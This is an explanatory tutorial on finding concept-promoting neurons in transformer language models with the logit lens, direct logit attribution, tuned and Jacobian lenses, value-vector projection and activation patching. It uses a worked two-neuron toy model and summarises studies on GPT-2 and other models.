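# Locating concept-promoting neurons with the logit lens, value vectors and activation patching

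## What is a concept-promoting neuron in a transformer?

A concept-promoting neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity makes words related to one concept more likely in the output. For example, a neuron promotes negative sentiment if its activity raises the chance that the next word is "bad" or "awful". Researchers look for such neurons to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour and whether changing those parts would change the behaviour.

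Researchers mainly use three tools to find concept-promoting neurons. The logit lens decodes a model's partial prediction from a middle layer. Value vector analysis turns a neuron's output weights into a ranked list of words. Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another and measures the change in the output. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, each layer adds vectors to a running total. All three tools rely on researchers being able to separate that total into its parts.

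"Concept" has a loose meaning in this field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". This definition allows for concepts that have no human name, but a search that starts from a list of negative words will only find a concept that someone has named.

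### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and this vector starts a running total at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running total. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream, where writing means adding.

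Each transformer layer has two parts that write to the stream. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of a film review can reflect the word "dull" at the beginning. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately and contains the neurons.

The model normalises the stream before passing it to either part, and again after the last layer. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Normalisation makes it hard to split the total into separate contributions, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream. The usual remedy is to hold the divisor at the value it had in a given run, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of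 Transformer-based Language Models*. Normalisation then becomes linear, and one can fold its weights into the next matrix.

The last step applies the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final stream with a token's unembedding vector (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

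Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore often measure a logit difference, such as the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good", which equals the difference between the two log probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that this difference also corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, the unembedding vector of "bad" minus that of "good". Moving the residual stream along that direction raises the logit of "bad" relative to that of "good". The measure leaves out every other word, and a third word may well be more probable than both.

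### The neuron as one term in a sum

Inside an MLP layer, each neuron has a vector of input weights, the key vector, and a vector of output weights, the value vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

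Here *x* is the residual stream as it enters the layer, *k* is a key vector, *v* is a value vector and *a* is the neuron's activation. The formula omits constant bias terms. The nonlinearity *f* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. So when the stream points along the key vector, the layer adds the value vector in proportion to *a*, and otherwise it adds almost nothing.

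After training, a neuron's value vector is fixed, and only its activation varies with the text. If the final normalisation is held constant, the neuron's direct contribution to a word's logit is its activation times the dot product of its value vector and the word's unembedding vector. Claims that a neuron "promotes" a word are based on this product.

There is more reason to expect a single neuron to have a meaning than a single number in the residual stream. The whole stream could be rotated, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this isn't true inside the MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. That makes neurons plausible units of meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they activate strongly for several concepts that look unrelated to a person and affect behaviour connected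 with each. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) treats this as the usual case. If so, a "negative-sentiment neuron" often promotes other things as well as negative words.

Recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has a second input vector, the gate *g*. The activation becomes a product of two readings:

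$$a_i = f(g_i \cdot x)\,(k_i \cdot x)$$

A gated model still sums over neurons, but the sign of each term can vary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a gated activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its value vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. A value vector that points towards negative words may therefore belong to a neuron that suppresses those words half the time. GPT-2 is easier to start with because it has no gates and its activations never fall far below zero.

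GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072), and GPT-2 medium has 98,304 (24 layers of 4,096). When Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for concepts in the words that single value vectors promote, each vector took 8.5 minutes on average. At that pace, GPT-2 small alone would take more than 5,000 hours, so researchers need a way to narrow the search first.

### A model small enough to run by hand

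A toy transformer has a vocabulary of three words and a residual stream of two numbers. It has two layers of one neuron each, with no attention or normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "good", (−2, 0) for "bad" and (0, 2) for "film". The first number therefore determines whether "good" or "bad" scores higher, and the second sets the score of "film". Neuron A, in layer 1, has key vector (0, 2) and value vector (−0.5, 0). Neuron B, in layer 2, has key vector (−2, 0) and value vector (−1, −0.5). The nonlinearity sets negative activations to zero. For some input text, the stream starts at (0.2, 0.5).

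| Step | Activation | Added to the stream | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Neuron A, layer 1 | (0, 2) · (0.2, 0.5) = 1.0 | 1.0 × (−0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Neuron B, layer 2 | (−2, 0) · (−0.3, 0.5) = 0.6 | 0.6 × (−1, −0.5) = (−0.6, −0.3) | (−0.9, 0.2) |

The final stream gives logits of 1.8 for "bad", 0.4 for "film" and −1.8 for "good". After softmax, the probabilities are about 78%, 19% and 2%.

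Neurons A and B both promote "bad", but they activate under different conditions. A's key vector lies along the "film" direction, so A activates when the residual stream already points towards "film", and it then adds the unrelated "bad" direction. B activates when the stream already points towards "bad" and pushes it further that way. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons like B enrichment neurons. In the 12 gated models they examined, such neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend towards neurons that remove the direction they detect. The label "concept-promoting" describes only a neuron's output, so it applies to both A and B.

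### Direct and total effect

There are two correct ways to measure how much neuron A contributed to the preference for "bad". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them with terms from the study of causation. A component's direct effect is the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. Its total effect also includes the influence that passes through later components, which are free to react.

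A's direct effect is the dot product of what A added and the direction for "bad" minus "good", (−4, 0), which is 2.0. Its total effect is the change in the logit difference when we remove A's contribution and run the model again. This removal is called ablation, and researchers usually do it by setting a component's activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the component may rarely take the value zero, which would put the rest of the model in a state that normal text would not produce. With A set to zero, the stream is still (0.2, 0.5) when it reaches layer 2. B's key vector now gives −0.4, which the nonlinearity cuts to zero, so B adds nothing. The logit difference falls from 3.6 to −0.8, so "good" now has the higher logit. A's total effect is therefore 4.4, more than twice its direct effect, because B activates only after A has moved the stream.

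B has no layer after it, so its direct and total effects are both 2.4. The direct effects of the starting vector (−0.8), A (2.0) and B (2.4) add up to 3.6. Adding total effects would count B's 2.4 twice, because A's 4.4 already includes it. Summing neurons' ablation scores therefore overstates what the group does, at least in a model built like this one.

In real models, unlike the toy, even a neuron in the last layer can affect the logits indirectly, by changing the divisor in the final normalisation, which affects every logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured this by setting neurons to their average activation, first with the divisor free to change and then with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for randomly chosen neurons, but for entropy neurons, which regulate how confident a prediction is, the direct effect (measured with the divisor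 frozen) was in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

### Reading, writing and causing

A statement such as "layer 8 contains negative sentiment" could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a researcher can read the concept from the layer, that a neuron there writes towards the concept, or that the neuron causes the model's output.

The standard evidence for reading is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, whose weights define a direction for the concept. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments in the tenth they had held back. Toxic text evidently leaves a clear trace in the residual stream, but this result does not show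 whether the model uses it. Suppose the toy stream had a third number that recorded whether the text was a review, and every key and unembedding vector had a zero in that place. A probe could read that number perfectly, yet changing it would not affect the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so accuracy does not reveal which direction, if any, the model uses.

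Experiments have found this gap between what can be decoded from a model and what affects its output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many smaller learned directions, or features. They then ablated sets of these features while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. Ablating features that ranked high both in the probe and in the model's own sensitivity flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the first group flipped 12% and the probe-only group 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have some effect. The size of the gap also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts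 in Language Models* (2026) reports directions that both decode a relation and control word predictions fairly well in two Llama models. In Qwen3 14B, the relation could often be decoded, but its direction only weakly affected the output.

Whether a neuron writes towards a concept depends only on the model's weights. We can check this without running the model, by taking the dot product of the neuron's value vector with the unembedding vector of each of the concept's words and looking at the sign and size. The result therefore doesn't show how often or how strongly the neuron activates. For example, if the toy stream starts at (0.2, −0.5) instead of (0.2, 0.5), neuron A's value vector still points towards "bad", but its activation is zero. Neither neuron then adds anything to the stream, and "good" gets the highest logit.

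To show that the neuron causes the output, one has to change its activation during a run and see how the prediction changes. The result holds only for the texts tested. Barez and colleagues require more before saying that a neuron corresponds to a concept. In their example, a neuron for "blue" must activate strongly whenever the word is "blue" and stay near zero otherwise, and manipulating it must shift the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Neuron A would fail the activation requirement for "bad", because the "film" direction activates it, even though removing it drops "bad" from the most likely of the three words to the least likely.

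## How does the logit lens read a prediction from a middle layer?

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. A researcher takes the residual stream after layer *ℓ*, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final normalisation, unembedding and softmax. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

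$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream after layer *ℓ* at one token position, and *W* is the unembedding matrix. The method needs no training, and one run of the model gives a prediction for every layer and position.

After the last layer, the formula must reproduce the model's real output exactly, so researchers can check their code by comparing the two. This check catches mistakes such as normalising the last layer's stream twice, which Rana (2026) reports happened in an earlier version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Rana corrected this and several other errors and reran every experiment.

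The toy model of the previous section has no normalisation, so its lens readings need only the unembedding and the softmax:

| Reading taken | Stream | "good" | "bad" | "film" | Logit of "bad" minus "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.56 | −0.8 |
| After layer 1 | (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| After layer 2 | (−0.9, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.6 |

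The top word is "film" at the start and after layer 1, then "bad" after layer 2. The logit difference shows that "bad" had already overtaken "good" in layer 1, when neuron A activated. Someone who looked only at the top word would miss this and place the whole change in layer 2. The logits or ranks of a concept's words are therefore more informative than the top word for a question about that concept.

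### What the lens showed in GPT-2

It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work, because training applies the unembedding only to the final layer. The post that introduced the method, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), describes a model on which it would fail. This model does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. Its middle layers would decode to gibberish, even though no information is lost.

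Two facts about GPT-2 make this unlikely. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer unless there is a reason for it to change. Training also used weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours many small changes over a few large ones.

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers decoded to nonsense or to shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers the model's eventual answer was usually among the top candidates, and the later layers refined the order. After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, while the correct word was "billion". The readings converge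 on whatever the model is going to predict, whether or not that is right.

The reading after the very first layer already resembled the final output more than the input. This was surprising, since one would expect the first layers to decode to the input word and the later ones to shift gradually towards the next word. In further plots, though, the input word often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, out of about 50,000, which weakens this result.

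Another exception came from a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens until the last few layers. Because the model copied the word at the end, its middle layers must have carried some usable record of it that the lens did not reveal.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured the layer at which the final answer becomes the top decoded token and stays there, using newly trained 12-layer models the same size as GPT-2 small. The average was layer 9.2, and at 39% of positions it happened only at the last layer. The answer appears late because most layers' additions are nearly perpendicular to the model's final logits, and an addition at 90 degrees moves the logits neither towards the final prediction nor away from it. Attention's additions stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every depth,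 while those of the MLP layers stayed near 85 degrees for most of the network and reached about 55 at the end.

Oskin argues that this arrangement is useful to the model. Attention averages information from several positions, and if that information lay along the unembedding vectors, the averaging would mix one position's prediction with another's. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention carries between positions by 10 degrees towards the unembedding directions. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. The effect was weaker at 40 degrees, where the ratio was 16, but the results support the view that much of the computation in middle layers happens in directions the lens cannot decode. A flat reading in layers 4 to 8 of a 12-layer model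 is therefore weak evidence that nothing relevant to the answer is happening there.

### Splitting a logit difference by layer

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can apply the same projection to one term of the sum instead of the running total. They call this direct logit attribution. If *m* is the vector that layer *ℓ* adds, or that its attention or MLP part adds, its contribution to the preference for "bad" over "good" is:

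$$c_\ell = \frac{\gamma \odot (m_\ell - \bar{m}_\ell)}{\sigma} \cdot (u_{\text{bad}} - u_{\text{good}})$$

The bar marks the mean of the vector's entries, *σ* is the divisor that the final normalisation used in this run, *γ* is the normalisation's learned scale, applied to each entry separately, and the *u* are unembedding vectors. In the toy model, layers 1 and 2 contribute 2.0 and 2.4, the direct effects of neurons A and B. These are also the differences between successive readings in the last column of the table.

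In a real model, a layer can raise the lens reading for "bad" by more or less than its attributed contribution. This is because the lens divides each layer's stream by that layer's own standard deviation, while the attribution formula divides every contribution by the final layer's.

The attributed shares are approximate, because removing a layer's contribution would also change *σ*. They add up correctly only because the formula holds *σ* fixed. Suppose the toy model divided its final stream by its root mean square, which is 0.65. The logit difference would be 5.5, and neuron B's share would be 2.4 / 0.65 = 3.7. Subtracting B's output from the final stream and normalising again gives a divisor of 0.41 and a logit difference of 2.9. B's direct effect is therefore 5.5 − 2.9 = 2.6, which the formula overstates by about 40%. A stream of two numbers exaggerates the problem, since one neuron makes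 up so much of the total.

The error in GPT-2 is of a similar size. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing each LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, one block at a time. In the resulting model the gap was exactly zero, and prediction error rose slightly. The 49% figure is for attention heads and the logit of a single correct word, so the error for an MLP layer's effect on a logit difference could be larger or smaller. Still, with an error this large, a modest difference between two layers' shares in the original GPT-2 isn't enough to tell which layer matters more.

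Cancellation between layers can also mislead. If one layer adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later layer removes it, the formula lists +2.0 and −2.0, so the first layer looks important even though none of its contribution remains at the end. This happens in one four-layer transformer, where certain attention heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote.

### Where the readings fail

The logit lens depends on a middle layer using roughly the same coordinates as the last layer, which isn't the case in some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

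The logit lens can be biased even when its readings are plausible. Averaged over many texts, an unbiased lens would give each word about the same probability as the model does. Belrose and colleagues measured the difference between these averages in GPT-Neo-2.7B using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The difference was between 4 and 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of two models from another family, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. The bias matters when searching for negative sentiment because a layer could favour "bad" on every text. A rise in the probability of "bad" on negative reviews is informative only if positive reviews don't show it too.

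Part of the bias comes from skipping the later layers. This assumes that they add zero to the stream, but their average addition may be far from zero, and the model may rely on it. The stream's coordinates also drift with depth. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of these coordinates differs more between layers that are further apart, and that a few coordinates have extreme variance at some depths but not at others.

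### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed is to train a small translation step for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix *A* converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the constant vector *b* approximates what the skipped layers add on average. Training starts from the plain logit lens and adjusts only *A* and *b* so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

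The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and its bias was much lower. The researchers also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed them from the model's own stream. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that strongly influenced the lens also influenced the model.

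A trained map such as the tuned lens can give the right answer before the model has worked it out, because training rewards the map for using any clue that predicts the final output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens gave fragments of words in the lower layers, then "Mars" and then "red" higher up.

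Gurnee and colleagues found that, in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely through the constant *b*. This constant is the same for every text, so the tuned lens's better predictions there reflected what the model tends to output in general. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.89, because a direction can influence the output while representing a clue to the answer rather than the answer itself. But it makes the tuned lens a poor way to find the layer at which the model's prediction settles on a negative word.

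### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when one nudges each input slightly. They computed it from the residual stream at layer *ℓ* to the residual stream at the end of the network, then averaged it over a thousand prompts, over positions *t*, and over all positions *t'* from *t* onwards:

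$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which *J* leaves its input unchanged. The tuned lens fits a map to the final prediction, while the J-lens estimates how the later layers would respond, on average, to a small change in each direction. Because the average includes later positions, a word can appear in the reading if the model is likely to use it at some point, even if it won't come next.

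The toy model shows how the J-lens differs from the logit lens. After layer 1 the stream is (−0.3, 0.5). When neuron B is active, it triples any change to the first number and adds the original change to the second. When B is inactive, the change passes through unaltered. If B activates on half of all texts, the average Jacobian doubles the first number and adds half of its original value to the second. That turns the stream into (−0.6, 0.35), which decodes to "bad" with a probability of 0.59. The J-lens ranks "bad" first one layer earlier than the logit lens does because the average Jacobian includes B's average effect.

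Gurnee and colleagues tested three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step, and the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than either of the others. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's directions from the stream disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, which they attribute to its purpose. They also describe the plain logit lens as very useful in practice and say its disadvantage is mostly in earlier layers.

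Averaging makes the J-lens hard to interpret in any single case. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them. It shows that the average favours directions whose effect grows across layers, stays steady across positions and is similar in different contexts. A direction whose effect depends heavily on context largely cancels out, even if it matters a lot in one text. One response is to use several averages. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at the company's request, predicts that the method will miss some concepts and produce false positives, and notes that most of the measured gain over the logit lens comes from counting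 later tokens.

The J-lens has done worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. An independent replication compared the two on 60 prompts, by the rank each gave to the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two were practically level at the remaining layer (ranks of 221 and 220). This test measures next-token prediction, where the original study also found the J-lens weakest. But the J-lens also did worse in a second test, on the tokens one to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The replication used far fewer texts than the original study (at most 150) and did not look for intermediate steps, so it doesn't refute the results on Claude. For GPT-2, though, the logit lens is the better-supported choice.

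In the replication, keeping only the largest 1% of the J-lens's weights gave it the best score at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens often do come next, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly whatever the text is about. Comparisons of lenses by rank should therefore include a check of the tokens themselves.

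### Following a forbidden word through the layers

Rana used the logit lens to study why models fail to obey instructions such as "Do not use the word Paris". Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The test used 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, and the model saw each prompt with and without an instruction forbidding that answer. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely response contained the forbidden word despite the instruction.

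The clearest comparison uses prompts on which the model, without the instruction, would give the word at least 80% of the time. These included 438 failures and 465 successes. Through layer 21, the word's probability under the lens was near zero in both groups. Without the instruction, the probability then rose almost identically in the two groups, to 0.94 and 0.93. With the instruction, it peaked around layer 25 in the successes and fell to 0.22, while in the failures it kept rising to 0.86.

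The gap at the last layer exists partly by definition, because the reading there is the model's output and Rana sorted the prompts by that output. The paths separate only in the last few layers, which is more informative. Direct logit attribution splits the difference among the parts of each layer. In layer 27, the MLP added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. So the MLP accounts for most of the gap, and it raises the forbidden word's logit even when the model obeys. These figures come from one model, and for words of several tokens they cover only the first token.

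### What a rise at one layer can establish

When the probability of "bad" rises at some layer, the answer has become easier to read from the stream, but the layer may have lowered other words rather than promoted "bad". In the toy model, neuron B raises the probability from 0.36 to 0.78. Its effects on "bad" and "good" alone would have raised it only to 0.68, and the rest comes from lowering "film". In a real layer, the lens shows only the combined effect of attention and thousands of neurons, so identifying the neurons responsible requires projecting their value vectors one by one.

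An earlier layer may also cause the rise. The toy model's largest jump is in layer 2, but neuron B activates there only because neuron A moved the stream in layer 1.

Later layers also may not keep or use an answer that the logit lens ranks highly at a middle layer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that they may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) traces a case in which models count the characters in a word and later layers suppress a correct answer that was present earlier.

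A low reading is just as inconclusive. Function vectors make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its residual stream. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes some that work even though the logit lens does not decode the answer. Rana found a milder example in runs where the model used the forbidden word. Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the stream from the run without the instruction. Replacing it at layer 20 or later lowered the word's probability, by 0.05 to 0.14 in layers 20 to 23, although the logit lens still gave the word a probability close to zero at layers 20 and 21.

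## How can a neuron's output weights be read as a list of words?

A value vector has as many numbers as the residual stream, so a researcher can multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with the stream. This vocabulary projection gives every token a score. The words at the top of the sorted list are the ones the neuron promotes when it activates. Geva, Schuster and colleagues read value vectors this way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), and the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues gave the derivation.

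### From a vector to a ranking

Suppose the residual stream is *x* and a neuron with activation *a* adds its value vector *v*. If the model decoded the result immediately, without normalising it, the probability of word *w* would be:

$$p(w \mid x + a v) \;\propto\; \exp(u_w \cdot x)\,\exp(a\, u_w \cdot v)$$

Here *u* is the word's unembedding vector. The first factor is the word's unnormalised probability before the neuron acts, and the neuron multiplies it by the second factor. The exponent of the second factor is the activation times the score *u · v*, and this score depends only on the weights. The activation is the same for every word, so a positive activation multiplies all the scores by the same number and keeps their order. One can therefore rank the words without running the model.

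In the toy model, the scores are easy to work out by hand:

| Neuron | Score of "good" | Score of "bad" | Score of "film" | "bad" minus "good", per unit of activation | Activation in the run | "bad" minus "good", in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Neuron B promotes "bad" twice as strongly as neuron A per unit of activation. B activates less than A in the actual run, so their contributions are close. At an activation of 0.6, B multiplies the unnormalised probability of "bad" by 3.3 and that of "good" by 0.3.

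Geva and colleagues treat a positive score as raising a word's probability and a negative score as lowering it, which is only roughly right because softmax divides by the total. A word gains probability only if its multiplier is larger than the average multiplier, weighted by the words' previous probabilities. A word's place in the ranking is therefore a better guide than the sign of its score. For example, neuron A gives "film" a score of exactly 0, yet the probability of "film" falls from 0.56 to 0.53 because "bad" has gained.

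GPT-2's final normalisation could also change the ranking. It divides every number by the same amount, which can't reorder the words, but it also applies a learned scale, which can. Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top 30 words with and without LayerNorm. On average, the two lists shared 64.5% of all the distinct words they contained, which corresponds to about 23 of the 30. The lists for a value vector and a random vector had almost no words in common. So the general theme of a list should be the same with either projection, but a word near the bottom of the top 30 may drop out.

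### Do the lists express concepts?

The 2020 study tested the lists against text, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, the researchers found the training text that activated it most strongly and checked whether the next word was the top word on the neuron's list. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose quickly, to 3.5%. That is low, but random guessing from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words would succeed only 0.0004% of the time. Matches were more common for neurons whose lists concentrated on a few words. One value vector in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated its neuron most, as in "owing in large part".

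An exact match on the next word is a strict test, since a neuron could promote a whole theme without ranking the right word first. In the 2022 study, graduate students therefore looked for themes in the top 30 words of each of 280 value vectors, ten chosen at random from each layer of GPT-2 small and of the Wikipedia model. For each vector, they had to find patterns shared by at least four of the words, describe each pattern, and label it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs).

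The students could connect 37% of the GPT-2 words with some concept, and 55% of the words from the Wikipedia model. One GPT-2 list contained relative pronouns ("which", "whose", "whom"), and another contained food and drink ("coffee", "tea", "burgers", "sushi"). The share of words connected with a concept varied by layer, from 20% to 65% in GPT-2 and from 40% to 70% in the Wikipedia model. So even the early layers, which had failed the next-word test, evidently contain some readable vectors.

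The students also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. They connected 16% of those words with a concept in GPT-2, and 23% in the Wikipedia model. They found roughly one concept for every two random vectors, compared with 1.1 per real vector in GPT-2. People looking for patterns in 30 words will often find a meaningless one, so a coherent-looking list is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap was wider for semantic concepts alone, which covered 24.9% of the words for real GPT-2 vectors and 4% for random ones. Geva and colleagues argue that the true share of concepts is higher, because the students judged rare words and word fragments without context. That may well be true, but some of the concepts the students found would still be false positives.

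Projecting a whole MLP layer's output works less well than projecting its neurons. With lists of punctuation and very common words left out, the students connected only 12% of the words for GPT-2's layer outputs with a concept. This is a good reason to work with single neurons, but it also means that no single neuron's list is much help in predicting what the whole layer will do. In the Wikipedia model, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical text, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

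Even so, a few neurons account for much of the promotion. In GPT-2 medium, Geva and colleagues examined the ten neurons in each layer that added the longest vectors. When a word moved into first place under the logit lens and stayed there to the end, the highest score it got from any of the ten was 8.5 on average, and their mean score was 1.3. When a word lost first place, their mean score for it was 0.1. Words seem to lose first place mainly because other words overtake them. This supports looking for neurons that promote a concept rather than neurons that suppress its rivals, at least before the last two layers, where some neurons strongly suppress the leading word.

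### Switching neurons on

If a neuron's list is right, forcing the neuron to activate should make the model produce more of the words on it. Geva and colleagues tested this on toxic language. They searched GPT-2 medium's lists for words such as "safe" and "peace" for less than five minutes and picked ten value vectors from layers 14 to 23. One promoted "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and another "thank" and "apologies". They then held the activations of those ten neurons at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text.

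An automated classifier rated 58.5% of the original model's continuations as toxic. Switching on the ten neurons reduced this to 30.8%, and threats fell from 16.4% to 6.0%. Blocking a list of banned words only reduced the toxic share to 46.9%. Switching on the neurons also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, from 21.7 to 25.3.

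The researchers also switched on ten neurons drawn at random from those whose lists the classifier rated as harmless, and 52.7% of continuations were still toxic. So most of the improvement came from what the chosen neurons' lists were about, rather than from disturbing the model with ten large activations. The experiment is good evidence that a value vector has the effect you would expect from its list when its neuron is activated. It is weak evidence about how GPT-2 normally behaves, because the model might rarely activate these neurons on such prompts, and never that strongly.

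### Searching for a concept

Reading lists one at a time is fine for finding ten useful neurons, but not for finding every neuron that promotes a concept. Lee and colleagues narrowed the search with a linear probe. Their recipe, which the search for negative-sentiment neurons in GPT-2 later used, has four steps:

1. Train a probe to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, and take its weights as the concept's direction.
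2. Compute the cosine similarity between this direction and every value vector in the model. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only how closely they point the same way.
3. Keep the value vectors with the highest similarity.
4. Project those vectors to words and read the lists.

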